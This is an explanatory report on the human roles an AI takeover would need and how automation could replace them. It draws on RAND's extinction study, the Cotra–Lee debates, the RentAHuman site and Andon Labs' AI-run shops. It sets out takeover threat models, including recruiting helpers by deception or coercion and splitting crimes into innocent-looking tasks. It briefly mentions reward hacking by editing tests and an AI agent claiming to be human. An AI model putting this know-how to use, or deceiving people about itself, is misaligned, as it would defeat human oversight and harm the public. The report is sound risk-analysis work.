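# Roles human helpers would fill in an AI takeover and how automation removes each

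## What an AI takeover is and what people could supply to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world's main institutions and resources and humans cannot reverse it. Discussions of takeover usually start from a misaligned AI, which is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Mild misalignment is common; for example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests sometimes edits the tests, which raises its score without improving the code. A takeover would require a far more capable system that could pursue an unwanted goal in the wider world even if people tried to stop it.

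Such a system would still be software, so it could not carry a box, sign a lease or give an order that soldiers recognise. People could do these things for it, and much of the argument over whether a takeover is possible is about who those people would be, how many would be needed and for how long. In this report, a human helper is any person whose action serves a takeover, whether willing, paid, deceived or coerced. The term does not imply blame, and many helpers would not know what they were helping.

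Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts the catastrophes that experts worry about into those where people weaponise very powerful AI and those where people lose control of it. Takeover by a misaligned AI is a case of lost control. The two categories can overlap, as they would if a general used an AI to seize power and then could not switch it off.

"Loss of control" has a broader meaning than takeover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and adds that even when regaining control is impossible, the result will not always be extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals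 and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through AI disruption alone, even if no AI gains control. In a takeover, some AI does gain control, and human helpers matter more because running institutions takes more cooperation than disrupting them.

A takeover also doesn't have to kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Chin and colleagues summarise three routes to disempowerment from work by Bales in 2024: AI systems may dominate people outright, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future in their place. A takeover might not even involve a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes states that bypass human input because it is slow and error-prone, until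 AI provides most governance and most economic value. The helpers in that scenario would be officials and managers, each approving changes that look like sensible efficiency improvements.

### Seizing power, keeping it and surviving without people

Arguments about takeover often run together three achievements that need very different amounts of human work.

Seizing power can take only a day or two, as in a military coup where a few units obey and everyone else stays at home. Keeping power takes longer and requires more people, because somebody must continue to collect taxes, police streets and run power stations. A ruler can do both while depending completely on the labour of their subjects, as every government in history has.

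Human work must be unnecessary only if the AI is to survive without people. If every human died, the machines would have to mine, build, repair and generate electricity for themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, thinks it plausible that they could do this within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she says an AI seems to need this self-sufficiency to carry out the full extinction of humanity.

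People often argue that AI cannot take over because it would need humans to keep the infrastructure running. This is a good argument against claims about human extinction in the near future, but a very weak one against the claim that AI could seize power. How strongly it counts against AI keeping power depends on whether the people running the infrastructure would know what they were sustaining, and whether enough of them would stop together.

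### RAND's extinction study and its critics

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. It is the most direct attempt to list what an AI would need, though it covers only the extreme case of human extinction. The team tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and that they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

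They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction, since people are too numerous and too dispersed. They could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens. Deliberately heating the climate seemed to them a true extinction threat, but they could not say how an AI would be instrumental in it.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists four requirements that came up each time. The AI must have extinction as its objective, be able to connect with key cyber-physical systems (the computers that run physical machinery), be able to keep operating without human maintainers, and be able to persuade or deceive people, both to get things done and to stay undetected. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI missing any one of the four would fail. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

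Two of these requirements are about people, and they are in tension. The AI needs human help at the start but must be able to do without it by the end, because the plan kills the helpers along with everyone else. Vermeer includes the second requirement because killing scattered survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse. In the pathogen scenario, as The Sociable reports it, the physical work requires either human assistance or generally capable robots, and the infrastructure that today's AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that left its subjects alive and working would not have to replace them by that point.

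*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, published by the Existential Risk Observatory a month after the RAND study, argued that RAND had set the wrong threshold by considering extinction rather than loss of control. Those who take over a territory seldom kill everyone in it. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. Losing control therefore takes far less than extinction does, and an AI that already held control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The group also saw no reason for an AI to wait for capable robots when it could hire people or persuade them to do the work.

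A reader replied under the post that RAND had chosen its narrow scope deliberately and that the talk of control changed the question. This is a fair defence of RAND's finding about extinction, but it does not make that finding evidence that takeover is unlikely. RAND's own publications treat the two risks separately. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls loss of control increasingly plausible and recommends that governments and AI developers prepare for it.

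The Dutch example shows that a conqueror can win a surrender with few deaths, but it suggests that a conqueror still needs people. The German army brought its own soldiers, which a misaligned AI would not have at the start. The occupation then relied heavily on Dutch civil servants, policemen and railway workers who stayed at their posts.

### Four things software lacks

The services a takeover would need from people follow from what software does not have.

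An AI has no body, so when a power supply fails in a rack of servers, someone has to replace it by hand. Physical work like this is the most obvious thing a person could supply to an AI takeover, and the one that robots could most directly replace.

An AI has only the permissions that somebody has granted it. Some people have privileged access, meaning permission or physical presence that lets them reach systems closed to the public. A hospital's systems administrator, for example, can open records that the public cannot, and a night guard can enter the room where the machines stand. AIs no longer lack this access entirely, since companies now give AI agents accounts and permissions of their own.

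An AI lacks legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A landlord letting a warehouse, for example, wants a tenant whom a court can hold to the lease, and an AI cannot be that tenant. Humans and companies do have legal personhood, so a person willing to sign for a company could be very useful to an AI.

Finally, people do not obey an AI the way they obey someone in office. Police officers clear a square because a commander with the right to give that order gave it. If the same order came from an unknown sender, they would call the commander to check. Legitimacy is people's belief that whoever gives them orders has the right to do so. A person can also provide political cover by taking public responsibility for a decision and shielding its real source from scrutiny. A mayor does this in a small and usually harmless way when she presents a consultant's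 plan as her own.

Each of these services is a role, and roles need to be counted separately from the people who fill them. The founder of a small company may fill three roles by signing the lease, holding the administrator password and carrying the computers upstairs. Running a power station is a single role but may take hundreds of people.

### Why most roles do not require loyalty

A willing helper knows the purpose of the work and wants it to succeed, out of conviction or in hope of a reward. A paid helper does it for the money and may never ask where the money comes from. A deceived helper believes something false about the task or who assigned it, and a coerced helper acts under threat. These categories overlap: a courier paid to deliver a sealed parcel is also deceived if the sender lied about the contents.

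In most roles, a helper would not need to believe in the takeover, because the helper's motive makes no difference to the result. A new power supply works whatever the technician who installed it thinks of its owner. A lease binds the company whether its director signed out of greed, fear or a misunderstanding. Employers already rely on this, since a warehouse worker need not share the firm's aims or even know them. People who kept a power station running under an AI government would not need to be deceived, because hospitals and families would depend on the electricity.

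Helpers' loyalty starts to matter when they can see the purpose of their work and have time to act on what they see, as when they must keep a secret for years or fire on a crowd. In his debate with Cotra, Lee granted that an AI could in theory run a whole society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly what it told them, but he did not think they would put up with it. He may well be right about a lifetime of such work, but his doubt applies much less to a single afternoon's errand for an employer the helper never meets.

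### What to ask of each role

Three questions apply to every role: what exactly the helper supplies, how many people must supply it, and what could replace them.

A description of exactly what a helper supplies should include how long the service lasts. Some needs are one-off, such as delivering a parcel or signing a paper. A helper who has a change of heart afterwards can still talk, but can no longer withhold the help. Other needs are continuous, so the helper can quit partway through. Continuous needs also take more people than they seem to. Staffing a post around the clock means filling 168 hours a week, which takes at least five people working forty-hour weeks, even if nobody falls ill. A takeover that relied on continuous services would be vulnerable to helpers withdrawing their help for as long as it lasted, whereas one that relied on one-off services would be vulnerable only briefly.

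Cotra told Lee that it matters whether an AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the figure is down to thousands or hundreds, she argued, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could contribute significantly. She would also ask how skilled the people must be, since an AI with the necessary expertise could direct people who have none.

Secrecy also depends on how many helpers understand the purpose. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that none of n helpers reports it is 0.99^n, which is about 90% for ten helpers, 37% for a hundred, and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand. The 1% is only an illustration, and real helpers would not act independently, since one arrest can frighten the rest into silence or confession. Deceived helpers mostly don't count toward n, which is a large part of why deception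 would be useful.

Cotra has proposed three thresholds for how far AIs have replaced people in a sector of the economy. The sector reaches adequacy when AIs alone can produce something, however badly. It reaches parity when AIs alone would produce more than people alone, so that removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when AIs alone would produce more than AIs and people together, so that removing the people would raise output.

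Her example is farming. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because the machines still need people to operate them. Farming has therefore not reached adequacy. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, each making the other productive. Discussions of automation often miss that a machine can multiply a worker's output many times over and still be unable to replace the last worker. In chess, by contrast, a person paired with a program can at best defer to it on every move, and so contributes nothing.

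An AI that had to do without people would simultaneously need somewhat more than adequacy, though not supremacy, in every sector it relied on. A mine running at 1% of its old output would count as adequate but might yield too little metal to replace the parts wearing out elsewhere.

Adequacy is also hard to observe. Cotra, who thinks AI research may be close to this threshold, argues that nobody would bother to hand the work over as soon as machines could barely do it, so a company could pass that point with its whole staff still working.

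## People hired for single physical tasks

The smallest physical job a person could do for an AI is an errand, such as delivering a parcel, photographing a building site, or attending a meeting and taking notes. An errand takes minutes or hours, needs no special permission, and ends before the worker has had much time to think about it. A plan that relies on errands might use one person or a few dozen. Customers already order errands through apps without meeting the worker, so the worker need not know who the customer is, or that it is an AI.

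### The argument that one deceived person is enough

People were arguing that an AI might need a human for only one physical task before AI agents could hire anyone. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives a well-known version. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work, though Yudkowsky has in mind a system far beyond that level. Such a system would need only some way of affecting the world, such as an internet connection. It would design a technology that could go on to build things without people. Since it could not make the first piece itself, it would pay or persuade "some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to do one short job by hand, and the technology would do everything after that.

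One person is enough in this scenario only because the invention replaces everyone else. The argument therefore assumes that an intelligent system could invent such a thing, and get it right, with hardly any physical experiments. That is a very large assumption. Anyone who rejects it will also reject the claim that one person is enough, and facts about gig workers won't settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky treats his example as a lower bound, since a more capable system would presumably find something better. This makes the argument hard to test, because a flaw in the example does not refute it.

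Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs with roughly human skills could defeat humanity without superhuman inventions. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such a population even though, like the AIs, it would have no bodies here. His AIs recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge.

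In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI's human allies do much more than run errands. For example, they rent property and servers and keep them running. An ally won over by a promise of better treatment also knows roughly what the plan is. The scenario therefore requires a less capable AI than Yudkowsky's does, but more involved helpers. In general, an AI that can invent less for itself needs more helpers for longer, which makes it harder to keep them all ignorant of the plan.

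### Splitting a job into innocent parts

Helpers stay deceived only if the job can be divided into tasks that look ordinary, and many jobs can. A baker, a hall manager and a taxi driver can all contribute to a surprise party without knowing about it. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal analysis, that an AI agent could organise a crime in the same way, by dividing it into individually legal tasks and giving them to people who each see only one.

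But splitting a job among several workers has drawbacks. Somebody has to put the pieces together, and that person sees more than the others. A worker who doesn't know what a task is for can't adapt when something goes wrong. If the shop has run out of the size on his list, he can't tell whether the next size up will do. He has to ask, and a useful answer may reveal some of the purpose. Some work, such as laboratory work, also needs trained people who would recognise what they were handling.

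Errands are cheap, so an AI can offset some of the unreliability of hired helpers by hiring several people per errand. Suppose a plan needs ten errands, each with an independent 90% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is only about 35% (0.9^10). If the AI hires three people for each errand and only one needs to succeed, the chance rises to about 99%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that a failed attempt does no damage. The plan also now involves thirty people instead of ten, and any of them might mention the unusual job to a friend.

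### What happened on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. Agents can search the site for workers, post jobs and place the payment in escrow until the work is done. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 postings publicly visible on 20 February. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the postings offered less than $10.

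Of these postings, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, meaning software sent them directly to the site instead of a person filling in a web form. A person may still have made the hiring decisions, either by writing a short script that posts jobs or by approving every message an agent sends. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and looked for further signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another sent workers' results to a program on the poster's own machine. These signs make it unlikely that a person typed each posting by hand, but a simple script would leave the same traces. The count of 99 could also be too low, because software that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary user.

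One posting shows how hard it is to tell who is behind a job. An agent asked for someone to stand at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a complete pipeline from software to the physical world, with no apparent human review, and both their coders marked it as relevant to security. But in the longer excerpt that Krook quotes, the agent explains that the drink is for its user, who will be waiting there. The user probably knew about the request, which may have been a joke or a demonstration.

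It is also unclear how much work anyone did. Some postings were for hundreds of people to do the same small task, so the 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the postings were at least partly filled, which can't be right, since they also list 168 as open and 50 as cancelled. They also write that 194 of the 295 "fills" came from nine postings, so 295 must be the number of places filled, about 2.4% of those on offer. Their breakdown by channel gives a lower rate, 0.8%.

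The number of applications is uncertain too. The text gives 50,953, but the figures for the separate channels add up to 29,953. Even by the lower figure, there were about a hundred applications for every filled place.

The site reported 539,000 registered workers and 4.8 million visits within two weeks. The 295 filled places amount to about one for every 1,800 registered workers. Of the 37 postings marked "completed", 35 had no filled places, so a completed posting doesn't mean that anyone was paid. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page, as a posting asked, and sent in a screenshot, but the poster never accepted his application or paid him. Krook notes that some users have called the site a scam.

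Very little of the work was physical. More than 90% of the postings allowed remote work, and only 14 required someone to be on site. Mehta and Deshkumar give those 14 as 8.3%, which matches a total of 168 open postings; they would be under 5% of all 303. The evidence from this site about AI-ordered errands is therefore limited to a handful of postings, on a site that was two weeks old and still a novelty.

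I would not read much about the behaviour of AIs into this.

The site is better evidence about workers, who signed up in very large numbers to do small jobs for strangers. A plan that relied on deceived helpers would need many people willing to do such work.

### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has produced firmer evidence that an AI can recruit people. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique managed by Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna chose the stock, designed the interior and hired two employees. One of them, Felix Johnson, answered Luna's advertisement on the job site Indeed and was interviewed over Zoom. Fortune (2026) describes a similar process at a café, where the lead agent listed a barista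 job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without human help.

People still did a great deal behind the scenes. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease and helped with permits, which Luna, the AI agent managing the shop, sometimes struggled with. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in total, far more than Luna's $100,000 budget. Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm before handing the café to an agent called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In the San Francisco shop, human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports.

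Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their wages. Luna recruited them, but they took jobs with an ordinary company. The experiment can't show whether they would have worked for an AI with no company behind it, which would first have to find a way to pay them and make contracts.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. That is a good reason to be wary of claims that an AI runs the shop alone, but less of a reason to doubt the reports of Luna's mistakes, since they do little to promote the product.

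Luna has made many mistakes. It scheduled nobody for opening day and had to bring in an employee at the last minute. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report on the first four months, says that Luna was down $62,000 and had excused 27 late arrivals. It had approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" and that an AI boss with no humans wouldn't work. Luna eventually dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan's (2026) *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* reports that it first needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written.

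In Stockholm, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

In these businesses, the staff often supplied competence that the AI lacked, although the usual doubt about hired helpers is whether they would be competent enough to follow an AI's instructions. The staff could do this because they knew what a shop or a café is for. An AI that keeps its helpers ignorant of a task's purpose, as with a courier carrying a sealed parcel, also loses their ability to catch its errors.

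A better model might make fewer errors. Luna started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its failures are evidence about only one model in one setup. But a plan made of many errands would need more than occasional success. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that one completed run shows that something is feasible but is little evidence of how reliably it works. They find much better evidence that AI systems have gained new ways to act than that anyone can verify the results.

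### Whether workers would ask questions

Workers on RentAHuman had little chance of finding out whether a customer was an AI. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that used a programmatic channel. Posters could change their display names, and one account used three, including "Claude". AI agents also sometimes say false things about themselves. Observer recounts that an earlier Andon Labs agent, which ran a vending machine at Anthropic's office, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

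Some people might take a job even if they knew an AI was hiring them. Luna did not tell applicants at first that an AI would be their only boss, but Johnson asked during hiring whether he would ever speak to a human. Luna said no, and he took the job. He is one person, and a human company guaranteed his wages, but his case suggests that an AI would not always have to hide that it is an AI.

Suspicious tasks also attracted applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar found postings that sought help with fraud, impersonation, social media manipulation and similar abuse. Their six categories total 35 postings, although their test of screening rules counts 51. Several of these postings drew more than 70 applications each, but some applicants may not have read the posting closely, and applying doesn't show that they would have done the work. People were willing to do such work before AIs became customers.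 Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com involved abuse.

The marketplace could screen postings on the workers' behalf. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules based on keywords and thresholds, which flagged 52 of the postings with one false alarm. They warn that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording. A plan split carefully into separate tasks would be even harder to catch, because each task might contain nothing suspicious.

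### Who is responsible when the worker knew nothing

Fear of prosecution is one reason people turn down odd jobs, but only when they know or at least suspect that something is wrong. Most serious crimes require both a criminal act and a guilty mind. Lawyers call someone who performs the act in ignorance an innocent agent, and the blame passes to whoever used them. Krook illustrates this with an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder.

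A misaligned AI in Saunders' place would have no legal personhood and could not form an intent, because the law treats AI as software or property. Its user may have asked only for something legal, and its developer did not intend a crime. If the "tasker", as Krook calls the hired worker, knew nothing either, nobody is criminally responsible for the crime. This is a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harms done by machines whose behaviour their makers can't predict.

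Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the AI, the developer and the tasker. Of the 20 outcomes, he counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. This tally overstates the liability gap, because five of the nine are for the AI itself, which the law can't hold liable in any scenario, even when a human is guilty of the crime. For instance, a user who deliberately sets an AI to commit a crime is liable whatever the tasker knew.

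The gap exists when the AI is misaligned and the workers don't know they are helping with a crime, which is the case that matters most for a takeover, but it may be narrower than it seems. A tasker who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance. A developer whose tests had revealed similar behaviour would also find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and Krook accepts that such evidence could support a charge of negligence.

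Krook proposes to close part of the gap by holding users and taskers strictly liable, without proof of intent, when they run risks that are common knowledge. Punishment would be useless after a successful takeover, so the rule would have to work beforehand by making people warier of strange jobs. It would also punish some workers who had been deceived, and it would do little to prevent errands that looked harmless to everyone.

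## The workforce that keeps AI hardware running

Keeping computers running is continuous work, unlike an errand that is over in hours. Fans seize up, power supplies fail, transformers age, and chips eventually need replacing. People do almost all of this work today, for ordinary employers at ordinary wages. An AI that seized control would need those people, or a substitute for them, for as long as it meant to keep running.

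### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that no longer depended on such workers would be what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI. Cotra defined the term in January 2026 as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

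Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power lines, cooling systems and buildings. Making more copies of themselves would be harder. For a while, they could train smaller models to imitate the larger ones, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could shrink the models no further, they would need more quartz, wafers, buildings and power stations. To grow by many orders of magnitude, they would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran short, and deal with the heat and pollution from their factories.

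The word "indefinitely" makes this definition strict, since it excludes AIs that could keep running on spare parts for ten years but would then fail. This standard suits extinction but is much too high for takeover, because Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked.

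Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if the utilities had kept their human crews and never bought the robots, it couldn't keep the station running after everyone died. Cotra doesn't see this as a flaw in the definition, because she expects companies in the AI industry to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, since the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology.

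This describes AI companies fairly well, but not electricity utilities. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *World Energy Employment 2025* that energy firms have a concentration of AI-skilled workers about 40% lower than firms in technology, finance, education and media. Cotra answers that AI companies can take over slow parts of the supply chain and run them themselves. They could probably do that with a gas plant next to a data centre, but it is harder to imagine them doing it with every mine, port and pipeline the plant depends on.

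### From the quartz mine to the data centre

The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, lists chips, chip factories, the makers of factory equipment, power plants and "everything else" that goes into AI systems. A great many people work in that last category.

The AI supply chain starts with mining. Globaïa's map of the chain includes Spruce Pine in North Carolina, which dominates the supply of very pure quartz, and Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, the mine behind China's lead in rare earths. Much of the quartz goes into crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. They grow the molten silicon into a single crystal, slice it into wafers and send the wafers to a chip factory (a fab), where machines build up the circuits layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet scanners, all of which come from ASML in the Dutch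 town of Veldhoven. Other plants cut up the wafers, package the chips and assemble them into servers for data centres such as the one under construction at Abilene, Texas, which will draw roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

The best-known companies in this chain employ fairly few people. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips, had 76,907 employees at the end of 2025, down from 83,825 a year earlier, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TPE:2330)*. A drop that large is odd for a company building new fabs, and it may only reflect a change in who counts as an employee. Stock Analysis lists 44,027 employees at ASML. Together the two companies employ about 121,000 people, though both rely on many suppliers with their own staff.

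Electricity employs far more people. The IEA counts 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024, but it defines energy employment to include work in car factories and on the efficiency of buildings, which an AI could do without. The power sector, which covers generation, transmission, distribution and storage, is more relevant. Batteries International, reporting on the same IEA study, puts a third of the sector's workers at more than 7 million, so the whole sector must employ over 21 million.

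The people who run data centres are harder to count, and there seems to be no official worldwide figure. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes skilled labour as a binding constraint on building data centres, as much as chips and power are. Construction needs electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians, and the American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 new electricians into the trade. Most of these workers leave when the building is finished. A much smaller group of technicians stays, but some of them must always be on shift.

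Adding up payrolls would not give the number of people AI depends on. Data centres use only a small share of the world's electricity, so most power workers mainly serve homes and factories. If that share were 2%, for example, a proportional count would assign AI about 420,000 of the 21 million power workers. That count could be too low, because a crew has to maintain a whole power line even if data centres use only 2% of its electricity. If most customers disappeared, though, the AIs could let most of the grid decay and maintain only the parts that supplied them.

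Payrolls also leave out the people an AI would need to feed its workers, treat their illnesses and train their successors. The IEA finds that grid jobs have 1.4 workers approaching retirement for every young worker entering, and nuclear jobs have 1.7, compared with an average of 1.2 across the economy. Two-thirds of the people the energy sector hires between now and 2035 will replace retirees. An AI that kept the power stations staffed but closed the technical colleges would run short of workers within a few years.

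### Tens of millions or a few thousand

In a 2026 debate in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, though neither claimed to have worked it out. Cotra wanted someone to map the whole stack, find out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and then track the number still needed as it shrinks. A thousand defectors or coerced workers could do all the work if the AI needed a thousand people, but only a thousandth of it if the AI needed a million.

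Cotra asked Lee whether an AI civilisation might get by with millions of robots and only a few thousand people doing the leftover jobs, much as people in highly automated factories still pick things up and put them down. Lee did not think so, because the leftover jobs are too spread out for all the workers to be gathered in one place. Even if a robot did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, he said, someone would have to be at that mine to do the other 1%. His other examples were logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. He was confident that the work would take more than thousands of people, but unsure whether it would take millions or hundreds of millions.

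An invented example shows how much the scattering matters. Suppose the stack employs 30 million people, spread over 20,000 sites. Automating 95% of the work leaves 1.5 million workers, 99% leaves 300,000, and 99.99% leaves 3,000. Now suppose each site must always have one person present. At five people per round-the-clock post, the sites need 100,000 workers between them, whatever the percentage of work automated. The headcount is whichever is larger:

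$$H = \max\big(W(1-a),\; 5S\big)$$

where W is the original workforce, a is the share of the work automated, and S is the number of sites. With these numbers, the sites become the limit once automation passes about 99.7%. Going from there to 99.99% would save nobody, because the remaining workers would mostly be waiting for something to break.

The formula makes Lee's case look stronger than it is, because it assumes five people per site and an AI would have every reason to use fewer. Many sites don't need someone present overnight. If one round-the-clock post could cover ten sites, the minimum would fall to 10,000 people. Reducing it to 3,000 would require each post to cover about 33 sites, which might work for solar farms a short drive apart but not for mines on different continents. An AI could also close sites, or stockpile what they produce and reopen them only occasionally.

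The number of sites is just as uncertain. Globaïa's map shows 394 real locations, of which 161 are fabs. At five people each, they would need fewer than 2,000 workers. But these are only the supply chain's major sites, and a single national grid has thousands of substations that a map like this would leave out. Anyone arguing that a few thousand people would be enough has to explain which of these places the AI could abandon.

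Lee also argued that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use bad humanoid robots instead. They might break down every week, but the AI could keep repairing or replacing a thousand of them. So the number of people needed might stay high while the remaining work was widespread, then fall quickly to zero without settling at a thousand, once there was little enough work for expensive, unreliable machines to handle.

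This works only if a bad robot can do the leftover jobs, even at a high price. If the jobs need something that no robot has, such as a hand delicate enough for a particular repair, a few thousand people could remain essential for years, provided that the repairs happened in only a few places. Cotra expects an ambiguous period of this kind, in which robots do much of the work and nobody can tell how hard the last few people would be to replace.

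The headcount may not fall steadily as automation advances, either. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand production. If each unit of output needs a hundredth of the labour and output grows a hundredfold, the company employs as many people as before. An AI that did not expand could avoid this, since the current number of chips and power stations would be enough. But if companies are racing to build more of both, the AI's dependence on people will probably fall more slowly than the automation percentages suggest.

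### What the workers know and never wrote down

Counting workers also hides differences in what they know. Tacit knowledge is what people use in their work but haven't written down, and perhaps couldn't. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and newcomers would have to rediscover it all.

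Cotra replied that AIs would already have gained much of this knowledge through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), because automating the Taiwanese worker's job would be profitable. Cotra also said that AIs might become good enough at learning in general that they would not need this knowledge in advance. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experimenting.

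Cotra's first reply depends on companies having enough reason to do the training, and Lee wasn't sure they would. A fab that replaced its staff would save thousands of salaries, but it might not produce chips much faster, since fabs have presumably automated most routine tasks and keep people on the night shift for when a machine breaks. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and anyone trying to build fabs outside Taiwan faces a shortage of trained people. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspected that the knowledge that is hard to move to America might be just as hard to move into a machine.

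TSMC's own figures give some idea of how much there is to learn. In 2025, the company made 12,682 different products using 305 distinct technologies. Between 2013 and 2025, its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system, or about 50,000 a year. This partly supports Cotra's side, because a registered secret has been put into words and an AI with access to the system could read it. The total also suggests how much know-how the work keeps generating. TSMC rewards employees for registering secrets, though, so the total may include many that nobody needs to run a fab, and it doesn't measure how much know-how remains unwritten.

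Her second reply is harder to test. Learning by trial and error is much slower in a fab than in software, because a wafer takes weeks or months to go through all the steps and one bad setting near the end can ruin it. A very capable learner would need fewer attempts, but each would still take just as long. Existing chips would keep working for years if the power stayed on, which would give the AI time to learn to make new ones.

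Lee's thought experiment also assumes that the workers are gone. In a takeover that left people alive, an AI could watch the Taiwanese technicians, question them and pay them to keep working. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI that wants to kill everyone, but mostly an inconvenience to one that wants to rule people. The technicians could refuse to teach the AI, but it could still learn by watching them for as long as they did the job in its view.

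### AI-directed human labour

In AI-directed human labour, people do physical work by following step-by-step instructions from an AI, so they could do jobs they lack the knowledge to do alone. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and advise them as they work. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, and coordinate many people on one complicated project. None of this requires better robots, which is why Forethought expects it to come before factories that run without people.

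Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate has three parts:

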